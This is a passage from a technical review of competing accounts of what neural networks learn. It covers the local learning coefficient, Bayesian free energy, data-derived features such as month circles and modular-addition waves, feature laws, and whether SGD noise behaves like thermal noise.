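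Let V(δ) be the volume of nearby parameters whose loss is within δ of the minimum. As δ shrinks, V(δ) becomes proportional to δ^λ, apart from a possible logarithmic factor. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. Halving δ divides the volume by 2^λ, which is 32 for λ = 5 and 1,024 for λ = 10. When λ is lower, more of the nearby parameters still have a loss within δ of the minimum as δ shrinks.

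| Loss near the solution | Volume within δ of the minimum is proportional to | λ |
|---|---|---|
| w₁² | δ^(1/2) | 1/2 |
| w₁², with w₂ free | δ^(1/2) | 1/2 |
| w₁² + w₂² | δ | 1 |
| w₁⁴ | δ^(1/4) | 1/4 |

Each ordinary curved direction adds 1/2 to the coefficient λ, and each free direction, in which the loss never changes, adds nothing. In simple cases, λ is therefore half the number of parameters that matter, as *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (Murfet, Wei and colleagues, 2020) explains. Curvature at the minimum gives less information than λ, because it is zero both for w₁⁴ and for a free direction.

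The coefficient also avoids the objection that Dinh and colleagues raised against sharpness. In the two-weight network with ab = 1, the solution (4, 0.25) is eight times as sharp as (1, 1), but both have λ = 1/2, because smooth rescalings of the weights don't change the exponent. For the same reason, the coefficient can't explain why training would tend to reach (1, 1) rather than (4, 0.25). The valley is about 2.8 times as wide at (1, 1), but this affects only the constant in front of δ^λ.

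### When the simpler solution beats the better fit

Bayesian inference starts from a prior, which gives each parameter setting a probability before seeing any data. Multiplying the prior by the probability each setting gives to the correct labels, then normalizing, produces the posterior. If L is the average negative log-probability of the correct labels, the factor for n examples is exp(−nL). With a flat prior, the posterior is therefore a Gibbs distribution with energy L and temperature 1/n.

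Near a solution, most of the probability comes from parameters whose loss is within about 1/n of the minimum. Their volume is roughly n^(−λ), so the region's total probability is roughly proportional to exp(−nL) × n^(−λ). Taking the negative logarithm gives the free energy:

F = nL + λ ln n

This is the free energy of the annealing account multiplied by n, without some smaller terms. The region with the lowest F is the most probable. Suppose solution A fits perfectly but has a coefficient of 10, while B has a loss of 0.01 and a coefficient of 5:

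| Examples n | Free energy of A | Free energy of B | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 46 | 24 | B |
| 4,170 | 83 | 83 | About equal |
| 10,000 | 92 | 146 | A |

At n = 100, B is about four billion times as probable as A, even though B fits worse. The odds reverse abruptly, from about 20 to 1 in favour of B at 3,830 examples to 20 to 1 in favour of A at 4,510.

A similar prediction follows from data compression, where a good description keeps the combined length of the rule and the data it fails to predict short. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues tested this prediction on a partly artificial benchmark in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026). As the training set grew, networks moved from simple shortcuts to more complex features in the same order as an ideal compressor.

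The theory also connects the coefficient to generalisation. If the model can represent the true distribution, the expected error of Bayesian prediction, measured as the average gap in log-probability from that distribution, is about λ/n. This result doesn't carry over to SGD, because Bayesian prediction averages over all parameter settings in proportion to their posterior probability, while SGD returns a single network. Murfet and colleagues point out that for a single best-fitting parameter setting, the constant is generally larger than λ.

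None of these results is about SGD. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, stress that SGD doesn't necessarily find the most probable parameters, but they cite an encouraging experiment by Carroll and colleagues, who trained transformers to solve linear regression problems from examples in the input. SGD first approached a general solution with a lower estimated coefficient, then converged to a memorising solution with a higher one. More training steps had a similar effect to the one that more examples have in the Bayesian theory. But the path account also predicts that SGD learns simple solutions before complex ones, so this order doesn't show that volume is responsible.

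### Why SGD might respect volume

*Almost Bayesian*, by Hennick and De Baerdemacker, argues that under simplifying assumptions, the time SGD takes to leave a region is proportional to the volume of low-loss parameters there. Similarly, someone walking randomly around a room with one small door takes longer to get out if the room is large. SGD would then stay longest where the learning coefficient is low, because those regions contain more low-loss volume. Mandt and colleagues had already related SGD to Bayesian sampling, but only near quadratic minima.

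Hennick and De Baerdemacker model late training as diffusion through a porous material, where dead ends and narrow passages slow the movement. In an ordinary random walk, the typical distance from the start grows as the square root of the number of steps t. In their model it grows as

t^(d/(2λ))

where d measures how quickly SGD reaches new territory and is at most λ. For a small language model trained on children's stories, they estimated λ = 32 and d = 21.4. The exponent is then about 0.33, so doubling the distance takes about eight times as many steps, compared with four in an ordinary random walk.

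Within a region where λ is roughly constant, they calculate that the weights settle into a Gibbs distribution whose temperature depends on how easily SGD can move through the region. With a flat prior, this distribution is a tempered Bayesian posterior, meaning the posterior raised to some power. Raising it to the power 1/2, for example, turns odds of 9 to 1 into 3 to 1. Within the region, SGD would therefore favor the same solutions as Bayesian inference, but more or less strongly.

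To test this, they trained 500 copies of a small network from different random starts to separate two interlocking crescents of points. The SGD solutions mostly had low coefficients. They then sampled the posterior using gradient descent with added thermal noise and grouped the solutions into clusters. SGD landed in one cluster more often than the posterior predicted. After they corrected for accessibility, the two distributions almost matched, with a divergence of 0.009, where zero means identical.

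The match is weaker evidence than it looks because Hennick and De Baerdemacker chose the correction's length scale by comparing predictions with the SGD results. They also started the posterior sampler from SGD solutions, so the comparison could easily miss probable regions that SGD never reaches.

They measured how far weights move in more models. When they continued training three language models that had already converged, the power law explained about 98% of the variation in distance. The fit was even closer for image classifiers, but this is a weak test of the power law. For one ResNet18, the exponent was 0.004, so a thousand times as many steps would move the weights only 3% farther.

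The theory assumes large batches, small learning rates, noise that can be described by a single overall strength, and a steady state. Hennick and De Baerdemacker acknowledge that label noise could keep SGD circulating instead. The derivation applies only within a region where λ is roughly constant, so it doesn't cover the choice between A and B in the earlier example.

### Drifting towards more singular solutions

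Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, does study movement between solutions with different coefficients. Take the loss

L = x₁⁴x₂²

The loss is zero if either x₁ or x₂ is zero, so the solutions form two crossing lines. Near a typical point on the line x₂ = 0, the loss grows with the square of the distance from the line, so λ = 1/2. Near a typical point on the line x₁ = 0, it grows with the fourth power, so λ = 1/4. Larsson calls the line with the lower coefficient more singular.

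Without noise, gradient descent would stay at any point on either line. If thermal noise at temperature T shakes the weights around the line x₂ = 0, the average loss stays at about T/2 whatever the curvature, as in the annealing account. The slope of the loss along x₁ is 4L/x₁, so its average is about 2T/x₁. Descent therefore pushes the weights towards the crossing at x₁ = 0, and the push grows without limit as they get closer.

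At the crossing, the weights can move onto the other, more singular line. On that line, the average loss is T/4 and the average push back towards the crossing is T/(2x₂). This push is a quarter as strong as the push at the same distance along the first line, and is too weak to hold the weights at the crossing against the noise. In the limit of small learning rates, the weights keep wandering along the more singular line and do not return to the first.

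SGD can drift this way without climbing over a barrier, whereas the annealing account had the weakness of requiring such climbs. The drift also occurs where curvature isn't informative, which extends the earlier finding that noise moves weights along a valley towards lower curvature. It is slow because the number of steps it takes grows as 1/η², so halving the learning rate η quadruples the number of steps.

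Larsson assumes equally strong noise in every direction. The loss must also equal its Taylor series near every point, which rules out many networks with ReLU units. Larsson identifies the likely motion on each part of the solution set but hasn't proved that the full noisy process converges to that motion. For ordinary SGD, the drift would also need noise that persists when the network fits the training data perfectly, such as label noise.

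### Coefficients rise and fall during training

Researchers usually can't calculate λ for a realistic network, so they estimate it. They add noise to the trained weights while pulling them back towards their original values, and record how much the loss rises on average. At temperature T the rise should be about λT. A small rise means many nearby weight settings work almost as well.

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) tracked this estimate in a language model with about 3 million parameters and two layers of attention heads. In the first 900 steps, the model learned which tokens (words or parts of words) tend to follow which. By step 6,500 it had learned common short phrases. The estimated coefficient rose during this period, then fell between steps 6,500 and 8,500.

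During the fall, some first-layer heads increasingly attended to the previous token. These became part of an induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences. If "Harry Potter" has appeared earlier in a text, the circuit predicts "Potter" when "Harry" appears again. The second-layer heads that complete the circuit had developed by step 17,000. *Measuring structure development in algorithmic transformers* describes a similar fall as heads specialise in small transformers that sort lists.

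Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, estimated a separate coefficient for each of the 16 heads in the same kind of language model by varying only that head's weights. Over training, the heads' coefficient curves started out similar and then separated by type, and automatically clustering the curves grouped the heads by function. In the second layer, heads that carried out simple algorithms, such as induction or matching brackets, ended with lower coefficients than heads that had memorised more phrases.

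The estimate also depends on the data used. The two induction heads had almost the same coefficient on ordinary training text, but one had a much higher coefficient on computer code. Disabling that head mainly hurt predictions involving punctuation and special characters, which supports the idea that it had specialised in patterns common in code.

Another test used text generated by a one-layer model, which contains only simple phrases. On this text, the coefficients of several first-layer heads began to fall around the time the induction circuit formed. Wang and colleagues suggest that these heads were losing simple phrases and starting to support the second layer. One of these heads helped complete words such as "Fitzgerald" at step 8,500 but mainly helped close brackets by step 50,000.

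These measurements show that the coefficient changes along with the representation, but not that volume causes the change. The falls in the coefficient are also hard to explain, because more data moves the learner to a higher coefficient in the Bayesian example, and the path account also describes networks that become more complex. A fall at constant loss would lower the free energy. For instance, halving A's coefficient at n = 10,000 would reduce F from 92 to 46. But Hoogland and colleagues consider a full theory of the falls an open problem.

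### Does a low coefficient mean a simple solution?

Estimates of λ are uncertain. The theory defines λ at a minimum, but researchers estimate it throughout training, when the weights are probably not at one. Wang and colleagues trust the ranking of their estimates more than the values. Hennick and De Baerdemacker found that the estimates also depend on batch size. They estimated λ at 39 for a language model with about 33 million parameters. The classical value, which assumes that every parameter matters in the ordinary way, would be 16.5 million. The true λ may well be far below that, but this estimate can't establish how far.

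The coefficient can also fall while a model gets worse on some inputs. Hoogland and colleagues trained a transformer with about 50,000 parameters on linear regression problems. Late in training, its coefficient fell steeply while many weights in its final normalisation layer went to zero. The model kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones. Losing those weights made the output insensitive to many parameters, which probably explains part of the fall and made the model simpler in one sense, although it hadn't learned a more general rule.

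The coefficient also predicts test accuracy poorly when comparing optimisers. Across many settings on MNIST, Hennick and De Baerdemacker found an average coefficient of 3.1 for Adam and 12.5 for SGD, but Adam's average test accuracy was lower, at 90.4% against 94.1%. The coefficients varied widely between runs. Hennick and De Baerdemacker suggest that Adam effectively changes the geometry of parameter space, so the usual coefficient no longer measures the relevant volume.

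Volume can even favour a useless function. *Renormalized Entropy from Symmetries* (2026) shows that descent with thermal noise is biased towards functions that change little when the parameters move. In one limit, a function that outputs zero for every input dominates, even if its loss is much higher than others'. The paper calls this "neural heat death". Favouring large volumes helps only if the loss still has enough influence to exclude such solutions.

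### Why a regularity might take up more room

A regularity lets a network fit many examples with one mechanism. Memorising the examples separately would constrain more parameters and so leave less volume. Induction heads have low coefficients and heads that memorise many phrases have higher ones, which fits this explanation. Bad solutions like the one reached by the ResNet18 that had first memorised random labels should also fill little of the space, which would help explain why training from random starts rarely finds them.

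If the account is right, architecture should strongly affect what a network learns, because it determines which functions are common in parameter space. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* cites evidence from Teney and colleagues that random networks have a characteristic complexity, often low, before any training. The choice of optimiser should matter much less. In the experiment by Dragutinović and colleagues, SGD found the shared structure and a simplified Muon did not, which counts against a strong version of this second prediction.

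The account also requires that the functions that are simple for the network match the regularities in the world. Two measures of complexity can both be related to a function's probability even though different patterns count as regular under each. Valle Pérez and colleagues found such differences among the measures they tried and left open which one best captures regularity in real data.

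## The data account: regularities in the data fix the features

The volume account does not explain why functions that are common in parameter space should match regularities in the world. Proponents of the data account argue that regularities in the data, together with the objective (including any penalty on large weights), largely determine the features a network learns, so any optimiser that can reach a low loss would find similar ones.

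### Twelve months on a circle

Suppose that how often texts mention two months together depends only on how far apart the months are in the year. In the simplest case, texts mention only neighbouring months together. This gives a 12-by-12 table with 1 for neighbours and 0 elsewhere. December and January are neighbours, so the table wraps around.

An eigenvector of this table is a list of 12 numbers, one per month, that keeps its shape when multiplied by the table. The multiplication replaces each month's number with the sum of its two neighbours' numbers. Take a wave with k cycles per year, so that month j has the number cos(2πkj/12). The sum of its neighbours is

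cos(2πk(j − 1)/12) + cos(2πk(j + 1)/12) = 2cos(2πk/12) × cos(2πkj/12)

The wave is therefore an eigenvector with eigenvalue 2cos(2πk/12), and the matching sine wave has the same eigenvalue. The eigenvalue is 2 for the constant pattern, 1.73 for one cycle per year, 1 for two cycles, 0 for three, and negative for faster waves.

The constant pattern has the same value for every month. The next two eigenvectors are the cosine and sine with one cycle per year. Using these two as coordinates places the months around a circle in calendar order, 30 degrees apart.

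Other links that depend only on the distance between months give the same waves, but they can change which wave has the largest eigenvalue. If texts linked only months that are two apart, the leading non-constant pattern would alternate between odd and even months. A circle appears because texts tend to mention nearby months together.

### From word counts to word vectors

word2vec is a method that gives each word a vector, trained so that the dot products between vectors reflect which words occur near each other. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, simplified its loss and showed that training then fits the dot products to a table with the entries

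Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / (½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ))

Here Pᵢⱼ is the probability of finding words i and j near each other, and Pᵢ is the probability of word i. The entry is 0 if the words occur independently and 1 if they occur together three times as often as they would by chance.

With d dimensions per vector, the best fit uses the d eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. From a very small random start, gradient flow learns them one at a time, along the same logistic curves as the two-weight network. If a pattern with eigenvalue λ starts at size u, it is half learned at about

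t = ln(λ/u)/λ

If the month table were the target and u were 0.001, the circle would be half learned at t = 4.3 and the two-cycle wave at t = 6.9.

If the data account is right, it should be possible to compute the features from the data without training. Karkada and colleagues computed the eigenvectors directly from two billion words of Wikipedia. Using the resulting vectors, they solved 66.3% of a standard set of analogies, such as "man is to woman as king is to what?", compared with 68.0% for word2vec.

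But the same word counts can give bad vectors. With unlimited dimensions, word2vec would fit a related table with entries log(Pᵢⱼ/(PᵢPⱼ)). The best 200-dimensional fit to that table solved only 8.4% of the analogies. The logarithm goes to minus infinity for words that almost never occur together, so rare pairs dominate the fit. Gradient descent stays far from that solution in any realistic training time, and Karkada and colleagues conclude that a theory has to include gradient descent's implicit bias.

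*Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) takes a similar view of models that predict the next word. It describes concepts as principal components of the training statistics, the directions along which the statistics vary most. In its simplified model, reweighting the loss made the network learn all the patterns at the same time, so the order of learning depends on the objective as well as the data.

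### Months, years and states in trained models

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) generalised the month example to any set of words whose association depends only on distance. In Wikipedia, the association between months falls off roughly exponentially with the time between them. From this falloff, the theory predicts that slow waves have the largest amplitudes, so the first two principal components show a circle and the faster waves add ripples to it. Years don't wrap around, so they should form an open curve. Places should produce patterns that vary slowly across the map.

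The predictions matched both word vectors computed from Wikipedia and the internal activity of Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model with two billion parameters. Some of the deviations also came from the text. The curve of years has kinks at the two world wars, which get unusually heavy coverage, and "May" is out of place in the word vectors because it has another meaning. Other deviations came from how Gemma's input is split into tokens. Each digit of a year is a separate token, so 1735 and 1835 are similar inputs, and the strongest pattern among the US states separated names by their number of tokens.

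In a more demanding test, Karkada and colleagues set every association between two months to zero and computed the word vectors again. The months still formed a circle in the right order. Many other words, such as "ski" and "beach", are also seasonal. Ten of them were enough to recover the order of the months, while number words were not. The eigenvalue of a seasonal pattern grows with the number of seasonal words, so deleting the 144 entries for pairs of months hardly changes it.

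This is good evidence that the circle comes from a regularity shared by much of the vocabulary. But the experiment changed the data only for word vectors. The evidence for Gemma is that the prediction matches the observation, without any retraining on altered text. The theory also doesn't cover context, which Gemma uses to recognise "May" as a month.

### Waves that add

Researchers can study features more closely in modular addition, where they can trace how the features produce the answer. The network receives two numbers a and b from 0 to p − 1 and must output the remainder when a + b is divided by p. In a network with one hidden layer, each neuron has a weight uₐ for each value of a, a weight v_b for each value of b and a weight w_c for each possible answer c. A neuron that squares its input adds w_c(uₐ + v_b)² to the score of answer c.

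After training, the weights are typically waves with a shared frequency k:

uₐ = cos(2πka/p + α)

v_b = cos(2πkb/p + β)

w_c = cos(2πkc/p + α + β)

The square contains the product 2uₐv_b, which in turn contains a wave in a + b. Multiplying that wave by w_c gives

½cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

plus terms that depend on α and β and largely cancel across neurons. The score is highest when c is the correct answer. A single frequency separates the answers poorly. With p = 113 and k = 1, an answer that is off by one gets 99.8% of the top score. But if the network uses all 56 frequencies equally, the cosines add up to 56 for the correct answer and −0.5 for every other one.

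He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained 512 ReLU neurons on the complete table of additions modulo 23. Each neuron ended with a single frequency, and together the neurons covered all 11. The unwanted terms don't cancel perfectly. In an idealised version with squared units, inputs a and b produce false peaks at 2a and 2b, each half as high as the true peak at a + b.

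One explanation for the waves is that they give the widest margin for a given size of weights, and gradient descent tends toward the widest margin in the classifiers discussed under the path account. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, proved that the waves give the widest margin for squared units and the complete table. A neuron's average contribution to the margin is a sum over frequencies, and each term is the product of the amplitudes of u, v and w at that frequency. If a neuron splits its squared weights equally between two frequencies, each amplitude falls by a factor of √2 and each product by a factor of 2√2, so the two products add up to only 71% of what one frequency would give.

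Solutions without this wave structure also fit the whole table, but with a smaller margin. The proof uses an unusual measure of weight size, based on the cube of each neuron's length. With ReLU units and an ordinary weight penalty, a typical neuron had about 90% of its power in one frequency.

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, derived the waves from the training data without assuming them in advance. For each first number a, they listed which second number goes with which answer. Each of these lists is a shift by a, and all the shifts have the same eigenvectors, which are waves for the same reason as in the month table. While the weights are small, these lists control most of the gradient, and each frequency develops almost independently. The amplitude in each of u, v and w grows in proportion to the product of the other two. If all three have the same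 size z and their phases match, then

dz/dt = Cz² − λz

where C is a constant and λ is the weight decay, the strength of the penalty on large weights. The wave grows only if it starts above λ/C. With C = 1 and λ = 0.01, a wave that starts at 0.012 grows and one that starts at 0.008 dies out. Growth is faster than exponential, so the frequency with the best start takes over the neuron.

The random starting weights thus determine each neuron's frequency, but the neuron learns a wave at all because of the addition table. Kunin and colleagues then encoded the numbers with three waves of strengths 10, 5 and 2.5, so that the frequencies were no longer equally strong, and the network learned the waves one at a time.

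If the data determine the kind of feature, a different task should produce a different kind. Wang and colleagues tested this with XOR, which compares two numbers in binary and writes 1 wherever their digits differ, so that 5 and 3 give 6. Their method predicted patterns of +1 and −1 instead of smooth waves, and networks trained on XOR developed those patterns. This is stronger evidence than another derivation of the waves, because the prediction came from the data alone. But the architecture still matters. The derivation needs an activation function that is curved at zero. Tanh has no curvature there, and networks that used it generalised poorly on modular addition.

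### From memorising to generalising

Grokking, the delayed generalisation mentioned under the annealing account, can occur when part of the addition table is missing from the training data. Wang and colleagues trained on 80% of the table for p = 113, with a tenth of the training labels replaced by random ones. The result depended on the weight decay:

| Weight decay | Correct training labels | Random training labels | Unseen sums |
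|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Learned | Memorised | 0% correct |
| 0.0001 | Learned | Memorised | Almost 100% correct |
| 0.0005 | Learned | Ignored | Mostly correct |
| 0.001 | Training fails | Training fails | Training fails |

He and colleagues followed the transition in a smaller network trained on 75% of the table. At first the weights grew quickly and the network fitted the training data. Each neuron still mixed several frequencies, and the only unseen sums the network got right were training sums with the two numbers swapped. Then the leading frequency in each neuron kept growing while weight decay removed the others, and the test loss fell sharply. After about 10,000 steps, weight decay was the main force, and test accuracy slowly rose towards 100%.

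These experiments are evidence against a version of the account in which the data alone fix the features. The networks in the first two rows of the table were trained on the same incomplete data with the same level of label noise, and both fit their training labels. They differed because of the penalty on large weights. A defender of the account can count the penalty as part of the objective, but then the objective explicitly favors some solutions over others.

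The rule was also not the easiest thing to learn, since the loss fell faster on the random labels than on the correct ones early in training. A coincidence can produce a stronger early signal than a real regularity. In the complete addition table, every answer occurs once for each first number, so the first number alone doesn't help predict the answer. Among 113 random labels, about 56 pairs match by chance, and the network can lower its loss by associating the first number with those repeated answers.

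### Two laws about weights and sensitivity

Two proposed laws connect the weights of any layer to the function the network computes. For a layer with weights W, the matrix WᵀW measures how strongly the layer responds to each direction in its input. The average gradient outer product is a second matrix that measures how strongly the network's output responds to those directions, averaged over the training examples. *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022) proposed that training makes the two matrices proportional, a claim called the neural feature ansatz. Later versions allow the second matrix to be raised to some power.

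Suppose a linear network with one hidden layer outputs 4x₁ and x₂. The sensitivity matrix then has 16 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If the two layers are balanced, the first has weights 2 and 1, so WᵀW has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and is the square root of the sensitivity matrix. A network with weights 1 and 1 in the first layer and 4 and 1 in the second computes the same function but violates the ansatz. The ansatz is therefore a claim about which weights training finds among those that compute the same function.

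The paper proved the ansatz for special cases in which one layer is trained at a time, and tested it on 127 classification tasks. Simon and colleagues list it among the simple empirical laws of deep learning. Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, looked for a version that follows from the training objective. If training with weight decay λ has converged, the gradient of the loss with respect to W must exactly cancel the pull of the penalty, λW. Multiplying this condition by Wᵀ gives

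WᵀW = −(1/(nλ)) Σᵢ (∇ₕℓᵢ) hᵢᵀ

Here hᵢ is the layer's input for example i, and ∇ₕℓᵢ is the gradient of that example's loss with respect to hᵢ. In the two-weight network f(x) = abx with x = 1 and target 1, setting λ = 0.01 gives a = b and ab = 0.99. The left side of the equation is a² = 0.99. The right side is the remaining error, 0.01, times the output, 0.99, divided by λ, which is also 0.99. The small errors left by the penalty therefore contain the information about the weights.

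On two standard image datasets, the two sides of the theorem were generally more closely correlated than those of the ansatz. Boix-Adsera and colleagues also built a task where the ansatz fails. The target was 0.02x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, and almost every input was (1, 1, 0, 0). At that input the output responds only to x₁ and x₂, so they dominate the average sensitivity. But fitting the much larger term x₃x₄ takes most of the weight. The similarity between the weights and the prediction was 0.994 for the theorem and below 0.068 for the ansatz.

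Neither law explains where features come from. The theorem holds at every point where training can stop, including a = b = 0 in the two-weight network, where both sides are zero and the network has learned nothing. It is also of little use for most of training, when its two sides are only weakly correlated. Both laws can be used to check whether a set of features is consistent with the function, but they don't determine which function the network learns.

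They still help test whether gradient descent on a network is necessary. A recursive feature machine predicts from the similarity between examples. It then uses one of the two laws to estimate which input directions matter, rescales the inputs accordingly and repeats. On addition with p = 61 and half the table for training, versions based on either law reached 100% test accuracy, after a delay like that of neural networks. Their feature matrices were made of blocks in which each row is a shifted copy of the one above, so the eigenvectors are again waves. This supports the claim that quite different methods find the same kind of structure. But the two versions learned different matrices from the same training examples, so the data did not completely determine the features.

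### What the data leave open

Supporters of the other accounts can reply that data permit many encodings, so something else must determine which one the network learns. The usual form of word2vec keeps two vectors for each word, one for the word itself and one for its role as context for other words, and fits only the dot products between the two kinds. Many arrangements therefore fit equally well, as in the linear networks of Braun and colleagues. Instead of a circle, the months could lie on an ellipse 100 times as long as it is wide, with the same loss.

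To rule this out, Karkada and colleagues assumed that training starts with one set of vectors as a rotated copy of the other. Gradient flow then keeps the two sets balanced, as it does with the two-weight network. Their derivation of the circle for this form of the model therefore relies on the path account as well as the calendar's symmetry.

Networks can also fail to represent regularities in the data internally. This happened with the symmetry of the Picbreeder skull under SGD and with the shared task structure under the simplified Muon. Both results are hard to explain if any adequate optimiser finds similar features.

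A weaker version of the account fits the evidence better. Small starting weights and weight decay are common in practice, and they may determine which encoding a network learns in much the same way across models. The data would then explain most of why different tasks produce different features, such as waves for addition and patterns of +1 and −1 for XOR. Separately trained networks should also learn largely the same features, apart from details that the data leave to chance, such as each neuron's frequency.

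This account explains why features track regularities in the data more directly than the others do, because it derives the features from those regularities. So far, though, it does this only where someone has already found the relevant statistic. Simon and colleagues note that real data distributions have been hard to characterise simply. For most of what a language model learns, nobody has a counterpart to the month table.

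## Does gradient noise act like thermal noise, and is it needed?

The annealing account depends on gradient noise, while the path account treats it as secondary. For SGD to work the way simulated annealing does, four things would have to be true:

1. Gradient noise is equally strong in every direction and at every point, as heat is.
2. The training settings fix a temperature, which stays constant until someone changes it.
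3. Moves that raise the loss carry the parameters over barriers between low-loss regions.
4. The temperature falls slowly enough for the parameters to stay close to equilibrium.

Noise could also help in some other way, so a separate test is whether networks do as well without it.

### Noise in a few directions

*Stochastic Gradient Descent Performs Variational Inference* (Chaudhari and Soatto, 2017) measured the gradient noise in small image classifiers and found that it acted in only about 0.3% to 2% of the available directions. In a network with 100,000 weights, that would be about 300 to 2,000 directions.

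They also worked out the long-run effect of such noise, assuming that training reaches a unique steady state. SGD still minimises a free energy, with a temperature proportional to η/B, but the energy term is a function determined by the network and the data that equals the loss only if the noise is equally strong in all directions.

For example, suppose the loss is ½(x² + 3y²) and the noise in each batch shifts x and y by the same random amount. With small steps, x has variance T and y has variance T/3, just as under thermal noise. But x and y also vary together, with a covariance of T/2 instead of zero. The points (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5) have the same loss, so thermal noise would make them equally likely. At T = 1, SGD is about 400 times as likely to be near (1, 0.5) as near (1, −0.5).

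The circulation mentioned under the annealing account appears here too. Suppose a kick sends the parameters out along the diagonal to (1, 1). The pull back towards zero is three times as strong in y as in x, so y returns first and the parameters trace a clockwise loop. A kick to (−1, −1) also produces a clockwise loop. At thermal equilibrium, clockwise and anticlockwise loops would be equally common. Chaudhari and Soatto constructed an example in which the circulation is strong enough for SGD to circle a saddle point instead of settling at a minimum.

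Chaudhari and Soatto looked for such loops by training a small network on shrunken images of digits for 100,000 passes through the data. The weights' motion had slow, roughly periodic components, and their positions stayed correlated over very long times. The gradient on the full data fell only about threefold, so the network was not resting at a minimum. These results are good evidence that the weights weren't just jittering randomly around one point, but weaker evidence for loops, because weights drifting along a nearly flat valley would also stay correlated for a long time. Chaudhari and Soatto acknowledge that real networks train for only a few passes, which may be too few to reach a steady state.

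It is less clear whether the noise is equally strong everywhere. Chaudhari and Soatto found almost the same noise at 20%, 40% and 100% of training. Baity-Jesi and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing Dynamics*, found that the noise changed in strength during training, and had to correct for this before comparing the motion at different times. In language models, *Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?* (2026) reports that the noise grows with distance from the starting weights. The researchers measured this in three OLMo2 models by moving the weights at random, without any training, so the growth isn't a side effect of the path an optimiser takes.

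### Noise that vanishes as the fit improves

The second requirement fails in the clearest way when a network can fit its data perfectly. Take the loss ½θ², which has curvature 1, with a learning rate of 0.1 and batches of 10. In the annealing account's example, the noise variance s was fixed at 1, and the mean squared distance from the minimum levelled off at about 0.0053. Now let s equal the loss, so that the noise disappears at the minimum. One step changes the mean squared distance from θ² to

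0.9²θ² + 0.1² × (½θ²)/10 = 0.8105θ²

Without noise, the factor would be 0.81. The distance therefore keeps shrinking almost as fast as it would under full-data gradient descent, and after 100 steps the mean squared distance is less than a billionth of its starting value. No steady spread remains, because the temperature falls to zero with the loss. To stop the shrinking, s would have to be 380 times the loss.

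In *SGD as Free Energy Minimization*, Sadrtdinov, Klimov and colleagues looked for this difference in real networks. They trained two versions of a four-layer image classifier on CIFAR10. The version with 8 channels was too small to fit every image, while the one with 64 channels could fit them all. Each run used a constant learning rate for 1.6 million steps, with batches of 128. The outputs of these networks depend only on the direction of the weight vector, so the researchers fixed its length at 1 to prevent changes in length from altering the effective step size.

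They then needed the entropy of the weights, meaning how widely the weights spread out during training. They took 1,000 weight settings from a stretch of one run, linked each to its 50 nearest neighbours and added up the lengths of the links. Longer links mean a wider spread and a higher entropy. This gives the entropy only up to an unknown constant, but the constant cancels in the definition they used for temperature:

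T = (change in loss) / (change in entropy)

If a slightly higher learning rate raises the loss by 0.02 and the entropy by 4, for instance, the temperature is 0.005.

In the small network, the loss and the entropy both levelled off, except at the very lowest learning rates, which needed more time. Both were higher at higher learning rates, and the temperature rose smoothly with the learning rate. The large network behaved similarly at learning rates between about 0.001 and 0.01. At lower rates, its loss and entropy never levelled off, and the temperature calculated from their changes over time within each run decayed steadily towards zero. A ResNet18 and a second image dataset gave the same pattern.

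Part of this agreement is guaranteed, because Sadrtdinov and colleagues chose each temperature so that the free energy would be lowest at the observed loss and entropy. Their finding is that each learning rate over a wide range has a single such temperature, which rises with the learning rate. The entropy estimate may also be biased, since it uses only 1,000 points in a space with very many dimensions. Because those points come from one stretch of one run, the estimate describes how the weights move within a region, not which region training reaches.

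They use a toy problem to explain the difference between the networks. In it, SGD moves a point on a sphere, and each training example has zero loss along one great circle, which is a circle that cuts the sphere in half, like the equator. Two great circles always cross, so a point can fit two examples perfectly, and SGD converged to such a point as its noise fell to zero. Three great circles generally have no point in common, so with three examples SGD kept fluctuating.

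The results for the large network were less clear. If it could fit every training image, the gradients from single batches should have shrunk in proportion to the full gradient, but they shrank more slowly, roughly as the full gradient to the power 0.78. With fewer training images, the exponent rose towards 1. The large network might therefore settle at a small positive temperature after all, but finding out would take an impractical number of steps.

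The learning rate and the batch size also probably do not act as a single control. In *The Anatomy of Implicit Bias*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared networks at the same training loss instead of after the same number of steps. The effect of the learning rate then largely disappeared, which suggests that the learning rate had mainly changed how far training had progressed. Batch size still affected how the updates were divided among the weights. If only the ratio of learning rate to batch size mattered, changing either one should have had the same kind of effect. The comparison used small artificial tasks, but it agrees with the earlier experiment in which splitting each step into 16 smaller ones kept the temperature the same and lowered the accuracy.

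### Barriers and glass

SGD often takes steps that raise the loss, but this doesn't show that it crosses barriers. Full-batch training also takes such steps at the edge of stability, where the weights swing from side to side within one valley.

Glass is a useful comparison because it forms when a liquid cools so quickly that barriers trap its molecules in a disordered arrangement, even though arrangements with lower energy exist. Glasses also age, meaning they change more slowly the longer they have been cold. Baity-Jesi and colleagues compared a standard mathematical model of a glass with four networks, from one with a single hidden layer to a ResNet18. They measured how far the weights moved in a given time, starting from different points in training.

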